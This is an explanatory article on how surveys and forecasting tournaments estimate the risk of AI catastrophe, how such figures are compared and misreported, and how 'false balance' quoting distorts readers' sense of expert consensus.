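The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 88 superforecasters, 59 experts on AI, nuclear weapons or biological threats, and 15 specialists in existential risk generally. Participants made forecasts, argued over them and could earn money by persuading others. Few changed their minds, according to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

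The institute asked how likely AI was to kill more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, a threshold it later used in LEAP. The median was 12 percent among the AI experts and 2.13 percent among the superforecasters. The organizers defined extinction as a human population below 5,000, and the median probability that AI would cause it was 3 percent among the AI experts and 0.38 percent among the superforecasters. The nuclear and biological experts gave 2 percent, and the general specialists gave 4.75 percent.

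The expert figures come from few people. Grace and colleagues give a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.49 to 10 percent for the AI experts' median on extinction. That interval shows how much the median might change with a different sample of similar experts. The experts' individual opinions ranged more widely.

People who gave a high probability to disaster from AI also tended to give high probabilities to disaster from pandemics and nuclear war. We wouldn't expect that if the experts and superforecasters differed only in what they knew about AI. Some of the gap between the two groups probably comes from different views of how fragile the world is in general, or from different habits in estimating small probabilities. The groups still differed most, in percentage points, on AI and least on nuclear war.

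### Forecasts by AI models

Since September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute has also published forecasts from four leading AI models, rather than human experts, on a dashboard called the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). Each week, each model searches the web and submits probabilities with a short explanation. The headline figure is the median of the four models' forecasts.

On September 10, the models' median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe killing at least 10 percent of humanity was 0.47 percent by 2030, 6 percent by 2050 and 12.3 percent by 2100. LEAP's experts gave 2 percent by 2050 and 5 percent by 2100 on a similar question, so the models' estimates for those years were two to three times as high.

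Individual models' forecasts for 2050 ran from 1.5 percent (Anthropic's Opus 5) to 7.5 percent (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6 percent. The median of four forecasts is the average of the middle two, and since neither of those could be above 7.5 percent, neither could be below 4.5 percent. Three models were therefore fairly close together, and Opus 5 was well below them.

These numbers have some value as forecasts, but nobody should report them as expert opinion. In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, and that researchers need to learn how far this success carries over to other kinds. A question about an unprecedented catastrophe in 2100 is very unlike a traditional one. The models also learned from human writing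 and can look up published surveys, so their agreement with any group of experts would be weak confirmation.

### Which figures can be compared?

The table gives the medians for the longest period in each survey. LEAP's sample size is a lower bound from the previous wave.

| Survey and date | Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP Wave 9, May–June 2026 | AI experts (over 200) | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 5% (2% if slow, 10% if rapid) | |
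| 2022 tournament | AI experts (some of 59 subject experts) | Same | 2100 | 12% | |
| 2022 tournament | 88 superforecasters | Same | 2100 | 2.13% | |
| AIRO, September 2026 | Four AI models, **not experts** | Nearly the same | 2100 | 12.3% | 1.5–7.5% for 2050 |
| 2022 tournament | AI experts | AI reduces humanity below 5,000 people | 2100 | 3% | |
| 2022 tournament | 88 superforecasters | Same | 2100 | 0.38% | |
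| Summit attendees, February 2026 | 59 safety leaders | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | 2100 | 25% | Middle half 14–50%; range 5–95% |
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | 655 AI authors | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 100 years | 5% | 41% said 10% or more |
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | 1,321 AI authors | Same | None | 5% | 47% said 10% or more |
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | 661 AI authors | Same, through loss of control | None | 10% | 51% said 10% or more |
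| AI Impacts, October 2023 | 2,704 AI authors | "Extremely bad" long-run result, if AI surpasses humans at every task | None | 5% | 38% said 10% or more |

The first four rows share a death toll and a deadline, so readers can compare them fairly directly. They can also compare the tournament's two extinction rows with each other. The summit's figure is best compared with the AI Impacts question with a 100-year limit, since both include disempowerment and their deadlines are about two decades apart. The typical safety leader's probability was five times the typical AI author's, though the summit's question also covered causes other than AI.

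The summit's 25 percent and the superforecasters' 0.38 percent are hardly comparable, because people who expect humanity to survive under the permanent control of machines raise only the first figure.

*Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a newer study with a more alarming headline, doesn't belong in the table because its threshold for catastrophe is much lower than LEAP's. In it, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophic results within five years. "Catastrophic" included more than a million deaths, a financial loss above $100 billion, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization. LEAP's threshold of 10 percent of humanity is more than 800 million people. An expert could, without contradiction, expect a catastrophe by this study's definition and put the probability of LEAP's version near zero.

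### How the choice of group moves the headline

A reporter looking for the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 could print 0.38, 2, 5, 12 or 25 percent, and each would be the accurate median of some group. The figure depends on who is asked and which outcome they are asked about. The tournament's AI experts gave nearly six times the superforecasters' probability that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. The choice of outcome matters almost as much. The experts' median for near-total extinction was a quarter of their median for the death of a tenth of humanity, and the superforecasters' was less than a fifth of theirs.

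The drop from 12 percent among the tournament's AI experts in 2022 to 5 percent among LEAP's in 2026 probably isn't a trend, or at least these surveys can't show one, because the institute recruited different people each time. About 42 percent of all the tournament's experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of its superforecasters, and LEAP draws more widely on economists and policy specialists. AI Impacts recruits in much the same way each time, so its figures are better evidence of whether views have changed, and its median didn't move.

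Profession seems to matter less than one might think. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy professionals in LEAP's first three waves. Those waves covered the progress and effects of AI, not catastrophe, so the result may not apply to estimates of catastrophe. But it fits the pattern in the table, where the highest median comes from a meeting of people who work on existential risk.

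A survey's average can depend heavily on who is recruited. The AI authors' mean for "extremely bad" was 9 percent and the safety leaders' mean was 34 percent. If we treat these as answers to the same question, which they only roughly are, a sample with one safety leader for every nine authors would have a mean of (0.9 × 9) + (0.1 × 34), or 11.5 percent. With equal numbers of each, the mean would be 21.5 percent. Both samples could accurately be called "AI experts", and their means would differ without anyone changing their answer.

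Superforecasters consider some AI harms more likely than experts do. In Wave 9 the institute asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster put the chance at 70 percent, the median expert at 62 and the median member of the public at 35. How the groups rank therefore depends on the size of the disaster. Superforecasters expect AI to cause serious accidents and attacks, but in the 2022 tournament, at least, they doubted that one would grow until it killed a large part of humanity.

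We can't yet tell from track records which group to believe. When the Forecasting Research Institute checked 38 of the tournament's short-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and both had underestimated AI progress. One result that favors the lower figures is that the participants who best predicted other participants' answers gave lower probabilities for every source of disaster. That skill may go with good judgment, but it is only weak evidence that their forecasts for 2100 are accurate.

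### Differences within one group

The median estimates of different groups are far apart, but people within a single group can differ even more. In the tournament, the median probability of extinction from AI was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters. Individual answers varied much more widely. With both groups combined and seven people who answered zero excluded, the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from less than one in a million to 37 percent.

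On the question that nearly all the AI authors answered, 58 percent put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome at 5 percent or more, including 38 percent who put it at 10 percent or more. That 38 percent is about 1,000 people, many times the 59 safety leaders in the summit's survey. A quarter of the safety leaders answered 14 percent or less. The summary "Safety people say 25 percent, ordinary researchers say 5" is accurate about the medians but omits this overlap.

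The safety leaders themselves differed widely. Their most common answers were between 20 and 29 percent, but nine of the 59 answered 70 percent or more. The lowest answer, 5 percent, equals the median of LEAP's experts on their narrower question. A reporter sorting people into camps would probably have called both the attendee who answered 5 percent and the one who answered 95 percent doomers.

Many researchers also see some chance of both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Grace and colleagues found that 68 percent of the AI authors thought good results more likely than bad ones. Almost half of these optimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Of those who thought bad results more likely, 59 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely good future.

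## How can survey figures on AI risk mislead?

Two surveys of AI researchers seem to conflict but can both be right, because one figure is a percentage of people and the other is a probability. O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London reported in March 2026 that only 3 percent of AI researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI. In the AI Impacts survey of 2023, the median researcher gave a 5 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction or something comparable. A writer can quote the first figure to present the danger as a fringe concern, or the second to present it as mainstream.

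### Three percent of researchers, or a 5 percent chance

The London team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" People answered in their own words, and about 3 percent of the answers mentioned existential risk. AI Impacts asked its participants for a probability, whether or not the subject worried them.

Suppose 100 researchers each see a 5 percent chance that AI will cause extinction and a 90 percent chance that it will fill elections with false information. Asked for their greatest worry, 97 say false information and three say extinction. A survey like the London one would find that 3 percent worry most about extinction, while a survey like AI Impacts' would find that the median estimate of the chance of extinction is 5 percent.

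The figures can also differ in the opposite direction. Suppose all 100 put the chance of extinction at 0.1 percent, but worry about it more than anything else because they think the death of everyone would be so terrible. Then 100 percent would name extinction as their greatest worry while the median probability would be 0.1 percent, so we can infer very little about one figure from the other.

Which harm worries someone most depends on how likely each one is, how bad it would be and how soon it might come. This makes answers ambiguous in the AI Impacts survey, which asked 1,345 participants how much concern 11 possible AI harms deserve over the next thirty years. Grace and colleagues note that a high rating could mean that people think a harm especially likely, especially disastrous, or both. False information, such as deepfakes, ranked highest, with 86 percent saying it deserves substantial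 or extreme concern. By asking about concern instead of probability, AI Impacts got results a lot like the London team's, where misinformation came third.

The 3 percent also depends on how the London team sorted the answers. The team read 3,718 answers and assigned each one up to three of 51 categories. The largest category, malicious use, held only 10.6 percent, and existential risk was sixteenth with 3.4 percent. But "alignment and control" (4.0 percent) and "disempowerment" (1.0 percent) were separate categories. Together, the three could make up as much as 8.4 percent, enough for fourth place, just behind misinformation, though the total would be lower if some answers fell into more than one of them. Some worries about alignment also concern decisions that people already leave to AI, not a takeover, and merging other categories would move them up the list too. Still, a reporter who writes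 that only 3 percent worry most about losing control of AI has misread the results.

The London figure doesn't measure how likely researchers think extinction is. A researcher who named job losses might put the chance of extinction at zero or at 50 percent, and might have named extinction second. AI Impacts' figure doesn't show how much respondents care, or whether someone who answers 5 percent thinks governments should act on it. The outcome is also vague, and AI Impacts admits that it doesn't know how much of the probability refers to literal extinction. The share may be low, since some participants wrote about other disasters in open-ended comments. The data therefore don't support a headline about a 5 percent chance that AI "kills everyone".

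Both sets of answers are also getting old, and neither figure reflects what researchers think after the advances of 2025 and 2026. The London team collected its data in June and July 2024, about twenty months before publishing. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but its FAQ lists the results as coming soon.

### Who answered and who refused

Most of the people the two teams invited never replied. If their views differ from those of the people who did, the published figures are inaccurate. Survey researchers call this problem non-response bias.

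Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he read the questions in AI Impacts' 2023 survey and declined to take part (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). He thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required participants to assume that somebody will build machines able to outperform people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answers to those questions could support alarming conclusions.

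Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the AI Impacts survey and later regretted it, because its questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation, as she generally does with requests for work from strangers. She suspected that the people who reply are more junior, or keener to make themselves heard. She also pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics.

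If many researchers who find extinction far-fetched reacted as Dietterich did, the median of 5 percent is too high. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, has replied at length.

Grace's first point is the response rate. AI Impacts offered participants $50 and sent several reminders. Of the 18,459 people with working email addresses, 2,778 answered, or 15 percent. The London team wrote to 99,516 people and offered no payment. It reports a response rate of 7.6 percent, but that counts everyone who started the survey. Grace compares her 15 percent with the 4,260 responses the team analyzed, about 4 percent of the people invited. Her survey also does better in a fairer comparison, between people who finished, which gives about 14 percent for AI Impacts and 5 percent for London.

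A 15 percent response rate still leaves out 85 percent of the people invited, and if all of them would have answered zero, the true median would be zero. Whether their absence skews the result depends on why they didn't respond. Grace points out that the invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, so most people who ignored it can't have been objecting to a question about extinction.

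Few people seem to have looked at the questions and then left, as Dietterich did. AI Impacts says that around 15 percent of those who saw any questions left without answering any, which works out at about 490 people. If all of them had put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome at zero, the share of participants answering 5 percent or more would fall from 58 to 49 percent, and the median would fall just below 5 percent. That is a small change for such an extreme assumption. The bigger unknown is how the roughly 15,000 people who apparently never looked at the questions would have answered.

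Grace also checked the participants who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median for extinction or disempowerment was 5 percent, the same as for the whole group. People who have barely considered the subject are unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey out of fear of AI, so this is good evidence that the 5 percent figure wasn't the result of worried people being keener to take part. It doesn't account for researchers who considered the subject, dismissed it and ignored the invitation. In 2024 AI Impacts added a link for people who wanted to explain why they weren't taking part. Twelve did, and two of them cited what they expected such surveys to lead to, but twelve people out of tens of thousands are too few to show why the others didn't take part.

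The survey also asked how much respondents had thought about the subject, and their answers make the 5 percent harder to quote as expert judgment. The lowest option included the example "I can't remember thinking about this", and a probability from anyone who chose it is a first impression. People who had thought about the subject "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median of 9 percent, though they may have thought about it because they were already worried.

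One figure on this point isn't safe to quote. In one table of the survey's January 2024 preprint, 71 percent of these more thoughtful participants put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10 percent. In another table, the median for the same outcome is 5 percent, apparently among the same people. If 71 percent of a group answer above 10 percent, the median must be above 10 percent too, so at least one of the tables is wrong.

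The biases AI Impacts could measure don't all shift the figures in the same direction. Women replied at about two-thirds of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People with a first degree from Asia also replied less often, but their median for extinction or disempowerment was 10 percent, so more replies from them would probably have raised the figures.

Some critics have also misunderstood the number of answers. Each participant got one of three versions of the extinction question at random, and 95 percent answered it. Only 655 of the 2,778 participants answered the version with a 100-year limit because most people got a different version, not because they skipped it. The random assignment makes those 655 a fair sample of everyone who took part.

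O'Donovan and colleagues, who ran the London survey, also accept that people who like answering such questions are unlikely to be typical of the field. Both surveys describe their participants as "AI researchers", but the London survey sampled a broader population. AI Impacts wrote only to people who had published at six leading venues, while the London team sampled people with AI papers on a preprint server, including scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it.

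### How much the wording matters

O'Donovan and colleagues in London object mainly that the AI Impacts survey asked researchers for forecasts, as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. They say this approach reveals very little about how diverse or uncertain researchers' views are.

The complaint about diversity seems too strong, since the middle half of answers to AI Impacts' general extinction question spanned 19 percentage points. But unlike a list of ready-made questions, the London survey's open question can show what researchers would have raised by themselves.

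The complaint about forecasting is stronger, because publishing a machine-learning paper doesn't teach anyone to predict the next century. Grace and colleagues acknowledge this. The answers can also be unstable. In their survey, the forecast date for an even chance of machines outperforming people at every *task* was 2047, but for every *occupation* it was 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so it is hard to see why the dates should be 69 years apart.

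Reversing the question also changed the answers. AI Impacts gave half the participants certain years and asked how likely machines were to outperform humans at every task by then. It gave the other half certain probabilities and asked how many years it would take to reach them. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years, compared with 17 years for the second group.

In a more extreme case, Ezra Karger and colleagues asked college graduates about existential risk from AI. One version of the question gave examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The resulting estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those from the ordinary wording. A drop that large would turn 5 percent into roughly 1 in 20 million.

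Grace thinks AI researchers who wrote "5 percent" didn't mean something minuscule. Someone who believes the chance is one in a million, and feels obliged to give a whole number, would write 0 or 1. Many participants gave 10 percent or more, and it would be odd if they all meant tiny numbers too. She adds that, to her knowledge, nobody has replicated the effect, and that people who have thought more about the subject don't give lower figures. Some of the zeros and ones probably stand for tiny fractions, but changing them wouldn't move the median.

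These are good arguments that most researchers don't consider the risk negligible. They are weaker support for the figure of 5 percent, since other wordings might have produced 2 or 10. The next survey could test the effect of wording by showing the lightning examples to a random half of the participants.

### How accurate results become false claims

Reports can easily turn a median estimate of a 5 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity into the claim that 5 percent of researchers expect this to happen. If 100 researchers all put the chance of extinction at 5 percent, the median is 5 percent, but none of them expects extinction. If five researchers put it at 90 percent and the other 95 put it at 0.1 percent, then 5 percent of them expect extinction, but the median is 0.1 percent.

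The false version understates how common the worry is, because it makes the other 95 percent of researchers appear unconcerned. A reporter can avoid the mistake by writing "half of the participants put the chance at 5 percent or more", as Scientific American did. Readers could make the reverse mistake with the London survey's 3 percent, which is a share of people but could look like a lower estimate of the danger when it appears beside the 5 percent.

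A different misreading reached a large audience in spring 2023 through *The AI Dilemma*, a talk by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin. According to Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, Harris and Raskin said three times in the talk that half of more than 700 top academics and researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction from AI. Harris promoted the talk with a picture of a crashed plane and the claim that "50% thought there was a 10% chance EVERYONE DIES".

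Harris and Raskin's claim came from AI Impacts' 2022 survey, which had 738 participants. AI Impacts asked 149 of them its general extinction question, and their median answer was 5 percent, so fewer than half could have answered 10 percent or more. Another 162 got a version about humans being unable to control advanced AI, and exactly half of them, 81 people, answered 10 percent or more. Harris and Raskin attributed the result of this more alarming version to the whole survey. Harris's phrase "everyone dies" also left out the question's wording about disempowerment.

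Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who wrote the Techdirt article, called the claim false and thought it absurd to turn 81 people into half of all AI researchers. She was right about the retelling but gave too much weight to the small sample size. Because AI Impacts chose the 162 at random, they could represent all 738 participants, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points. A sample four times as large gave a similar result in 2023. But a sample of participants, whatever its size, can't show how the people who ignored the survey would have answered. An accurate sentence would have been: "Half of the 162 researchers who answered this question saw at least a 10 percent chance that people's inability to control advanced AI will lead to extinction or a similarly severe loss of power."

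The Forecasting Research Institute made a subtler mistake in the first report on its own panel, LEAP, when it stated that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The number was actually the experts' average forecast of the share of the panel that will choose "rapid" over "slow" or "moderate" in 2030. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the forum writer titotal showed how much that forecast share and the chance of rapid progress can differ.

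In a simplified version of titotal's example, an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23 percent chance. If it happens, the expert expects 90 percent of the panel to recognize it. If it doesn't, the expert still expects 20 percent of the panel to choose "rapid". The average of these, weighted by their chances, is (0.23 × 90) + (0.77 × 20), or about 36. So the expert should answer "36 percent of panelists" while believing that rapid progress has a 23 percent chance.

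Even that depends on how the institute scores answers. It penalizes the squared error, so the best answer is the weighted average. If it penalized the absolute error instead, the same expert's best answer would be 20, the result they think more likely.

The institute corrected the wording in three places after titotal and another forum user raised the problem. But it couldn't correct the answers, and some panelists had probably misread the question too. The question ran to three and a half pages, including descriptions of the three scenarios, and one superforecaster who answered it admitted to misreading it. We therefore don't know how panelists understood the question behind the 23 percent figure.

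The institute asked indirectly because people in 2030 may still disagree about how rapid progress has been, but anyone will be able to count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. The institute's researchers also argued that the report's main findings rested on other evidence, and titotal accepted that the error didn't undermine the report as a whole. titotal proposes asking panelists directly how likely rapid progress is, and then asking a second question that somebody can score.

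### Are the numbers false precision?

Some critics would object even to an accurate report of a well-run survey. They think putting a percentage on human extinction is false precision, because the number looks like a measurement even though nobody has measured the risk.

Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and thinks collecting more hunches doesn't help, because the median of many baseless numbers is also baseless. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026), a software engineer, worries more about how the public interprets the numbers. Gold accepts that technical people can use such probabilities to compare and revise their beliefs. But when the public hears "10 percent" from a senior researcher, they assume it resembles an epidemiologist's estimate, which draws on past outbreaks and well-understood biology. Gold wants researchers to warn people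 and explain how things could go wrong without attaching a number.

Harford suggests that a forecast could be accurate and still be of little use. In his example, planners at a mainframe computer maker carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Their figures may have been right, but they had not asked what form the computers would take, and customers went on to buy laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government with a correct p(doom) of 5 percent would still not know what to guard against.

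Geoffrey Hinton, whose estimates newspapers often quote, has voiced a similar doubt. Harford reports that Hinton told the BBC that a p(doom) of 10 percent was "not unreasonable", but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". A reporter who prints only the 10 percent leaves out Hinton's doubt about such estimates.

Grace accepts part of this criticism. In AI Impacts' FAQ she writes that there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable. She defends publishing them on two grounds. First, the surveys show that some people who work in AI worry about extinction. People have often assumed that none do, which would be very reassuring if it were true. Second, governments have to guess anyway. A minister who decides to hurry a technology along, or to regulate it carefully, is already guessing how large its benefits and harms will be. Grace would rather have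 the guesses of many fairly well-informed people than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision.

Her first argument is stronger because it depends only on honest answers, not accurate forecasts. The second shows that somebody has to guess, but not that AI researchers guess well. It does count against Gold's proposal, though, because removing the number from a warning makes it vaguer without adding any evidence. If a researcher says there is "a real danger" of extinction, one reader may think of 1 percent and another of 40, and nobody can later say that the researcher was wrong. Harford makes the same point about economic forecasters, who can sound authoritative by predicting a "crisis" without defining it or setting a date.

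### Forecasts that somebody can check

Nobody could check a forecast of human extinction after it came true, but people can check forecasts of smaller harms. LEAP's median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. If such an event happens, the experts gave a one-in-four chance that it will come by 2031, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Multiplying the two gives a chance of very roughly 15 percent by 2031. The experts most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

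Cybercrime losses will allow an earlier check of expert forecasts. The FBI put reported losses at nearly $21 billion for 2025. The median expert predicted $25 billion for 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid.

Strict rules make it possible to score a forecast, but they can exclude an event very close to what people had in mind. The experts gave even odds that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models. The institute didn't count this because Anthropic had already released the models.

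Harford thinks smaller losses might well tell us something about larger risks. They might, but the step from 50 deaths to the death of the whole population is very large, and the experts disagree about it more than about industrial accidents. Someone could predict every such accident correctly and still be wrong about whether an AI system would ever try to take control.

The 38 questions that the Forecasting Research Institute has scored from its 2022 tournament include four on how well AI would do at difficult tests. Three of these were standard benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability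 that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters underestimated AI by more than the experts did. But all four errors had the same cause, the rapid improvement in language models, so they weren't independent. By contrast, the forecasters overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be far cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least thirty times as much as they did.

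The results across all 38 questions partly support both sides of the argument over false precision. Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and another that extended the current trend, which supports Shendruk's doubts about expert intuition. But Shendruk also writes that expert guesses are no better than anyone else's, and on these questions they were much better. A comparison group of educated members of the public would have ranked around the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants.

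The participants' median forecasts were also much more accurate than a typical individual's, though still not clearly better than extending the trend. Shendruk's claim that pooling hunches achieves nothing is therefore false as a general rule. It could still be true of extinction forecasts, because pooling cancels errors in different directions but leaves any error that people share.

The most important result for p(doom) is that the institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-range questions and their estimates of the long-range risks. The best forecasters didn't give systematically higher or lower probabilities of catastrophe than the worst. This record can't be used to argue that the true risk is nearer to 0.1 percent or to 20 percent, or to show that the question is meaningless.

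Critics are right that a p(doom) isn't a measurement of the danger, and that a difference between 5 and 6 percent means nothing. But AI Impacts still measured what researchers believe, though imperfectly. Its finding that most participants don't dismiss the risk held up across several question wordings and among people who had barely thought about the risk.

More of the tournament's questions come due in 2030, and the institute will then be able to test whether people who forecast well over eight years see the long-range risks differently. One of the questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022, the superforecasters gave that a 1 percent chance and the experts gave it 9 percent.

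## What do readers conclude from two opposing experts?

When a news story quotes one expert on each side, readers tend to think experts agree less than they do, even if the story also gives the exact split. Derek Koehler, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo, showed this in four online experiments, reported in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016). He told every participant how many film critics or economists on a panel took each side. Some participants also saw one comment from each side. The comments shouldn't have changed anyone's view of how much the panel agreed, because the count already included the people who made them.

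### Film critics

Three of the experiments used reviews of ten films, with the titles and names removed. Critics agreed that five of the films were good, and were divided or lukewarm about the other five. Participants saw how many reviews of each film were positive, mixed and negative, then estimated its overall score out of 100 on a review website. One group also read excerpts from the most positive and the most negative review. The table gives the average estimates.

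| Experiment | Participants | Good films, count only | Good films, count and quotes | Mediocre films, count only | Mediocre films, count and quotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 184 | 90.0 | 88.4 | 54.6 | 54.1 |
| Second | 275 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 56.4 | 54.3 |
| Third | 281 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 53.8 | 53.5 |

(The second and third experiments included another group, who read excerpts from two typical reviews.)

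The opposing quotes lowered the estimates for good films by 1.6 to 4.9 points, and those for mediocre films by about 2 points at most. Koehler also measured the gap between the estimates for good and mediocre films, after adjusting for how widely each person spread their scores. The gap was smaller among people who read opposing quotes, by 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations in the three experiments. The effect was largest in the third, where participants had to rate each excerpt and so couldn't skip it. Koehler suspects that quotes have more influence in real news, where they usually attract more attention than a statistic.

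Koehler excluded participants who barely distinguished the good films from the mediocre ones, even though he was measuring that skill. If the quotes had confused some people that badly, excluding them would have hidden part of the effect.

Participants in the third experiment also rated how much the critics had agreed in general. The average rating was 3.63 with the count alone and 2.53 with opposing quotes, a drop of about one standard deviation. This looks far more serious than a few points on a film's score, but some participants may only have been describing what they had read. The question was about the reviews they had been shown, and the group with opposing quotes had just read ten pairs that really did disagree.

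The people who read two typical reviews gave an average rating of 4.48, well above the rating from the count alone. So quotes from the middle of a group can make it seem more united than the count alone does.

### Economists

In the fourth experiment, each of 393 participants saw one of four statements that a panel of leading US economists had judged. The first four columns are from Koehler. The last is a rough calculation of how often two economists picked at random would give the same answer.

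| Statement, shortened | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree | Two share a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% | 87% |
| Surge pricing for taxis makes consumers better off | 86% | 10% | 4% | 75% |
| Automation is a central reason for stagnant US wages | 40% | 35% | 24% | 34% |
| A higher minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% | 35% |

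For the carbon tax, the chance that both experts agree is 0.93 × 0.93, or about 86 percent. Adding the small chances that both are uncertain or both disagree, the chance that they give the same answer is about 87 percent.

Participants rated the economists' agreement from 1 to 7, estimated the chance that two randomly chosen panelists would share a view, and predicted how many of 20 further economists would agree with the statement. Koehler combined the three answers into one measure. On the carbon tax and surge pricing, where the economists largely agreed, people who also read opposing comments perceived clearly less agreement than people who saw only the percentages. On the two divisive statements, the comments made little difference.

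The contrast between high-consensus and low-consensus statements was clear on only two of the three questions, the general rating and the one about two panelists. For the prediction about 20 more economists, it was small enough that chance could explain it. The quotes may have changed people's impression of agreement more than their estimates of how many economists agreed.

Participants also judged whether the economists agreed enough for governments to base policy on their view. Opposing comments again lowered these judgments more on the high-consensus statements. Placing the percentages above or below the comments had no detectable effect on perceived agreement, so putting the numbers first is unlikely to solve the problem.

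Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance* misreported the experiment, stating that people who read the comments were "about one-third less likely to believe there was consensus". Koehler asked for ratings and estimates, not whether a consensus existed, so the result isn't a drop in the share of people who believed in one.

In *Not every story has two sides*, Han, Snook and Day (2024) found a similar pattern in a later experiment on a very different subject, a police interrogation tactic. They told 254 participants that experts either largely agreed or largely disagreed about the tactic. Reading two opposing arguments lowered perceived consensus, especially among those told that experts largely agreed.

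The effect doesn't appear in every study. Koehler cites a 2004 study of global-warming coverage in which a comment from a dissenting expert had no reliable effect on how certain the science seemed. In a second study, from 2012, opposing articles made readers see more uncertainty on one issue and less on another.

### Why two quotes can outweigh a count

The first of Koehler's four possible explanations is that people don't allow for how the evidence was chosen. In an older experiment, participants watched an interview with a sadistic prison guard. Even when they knew the interviewer had picked him for being unusually cruel, they thought worse of prison guards in general. Similarly, readers may know that a dissenter speaks for 2 percent of economists and still give their comment too much weight.

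The second possibility is that two opposing comments lead readers to divide expert opinion into two groups. People who divide possibilities into two tend to give each about the same weight, so these readers' estimates of expert opinion would move toward an even split. The third is that conflict itself makes people less confident. They find it harder to form a coherent account of the issue, so they answer more cautiously about everything connected with it, including how much experts agree.

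Koehler calls the fourth explanation dilution. Two comments that cancel each other out contain no useful information, and useless information can weaken the effect of useful information presented with it. He thinks this explanation is less likely. In the second film experiment, two typical excerpts also added little to the count, but they didn't blur the difference between good and mediocre films as opposing excerpts did.

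These explanations suggest different remedies. If readers assume that experts are evenly split, quoting experts in proportion to how many hold each view should help. If the problem is the conflict between the quoted experts, telling readers that the journalist deliberately picked two people who disagree might help. Koehler tested neither remedy, but other researchers have since tried versions of both.

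### Does stating the weight of evidence help?

The usual proposal is to keep both sides and add a sentence about where most experts stand. Kohl, Kim and colleagues (2016) found in *The influence of weight-of-evidence strategies on audience perceptions of (un)certainty* that describing how experts divide between competing claims can reduce some of the uncertainty readers feel about lopsided disputes.

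Imundo and the psychologist David Rapp (2021) got a stronger result in three experiments on climate change. Participants read a contrarian view, either alone or beside the consensus view. In both cases they lowered their estimates of how far experts agree, whether or not the contrarian had relevant expertise. But participants who then read a statement about the weight of evidence did not lower their estimates, and some of their beliefs moved closer to the consensus.

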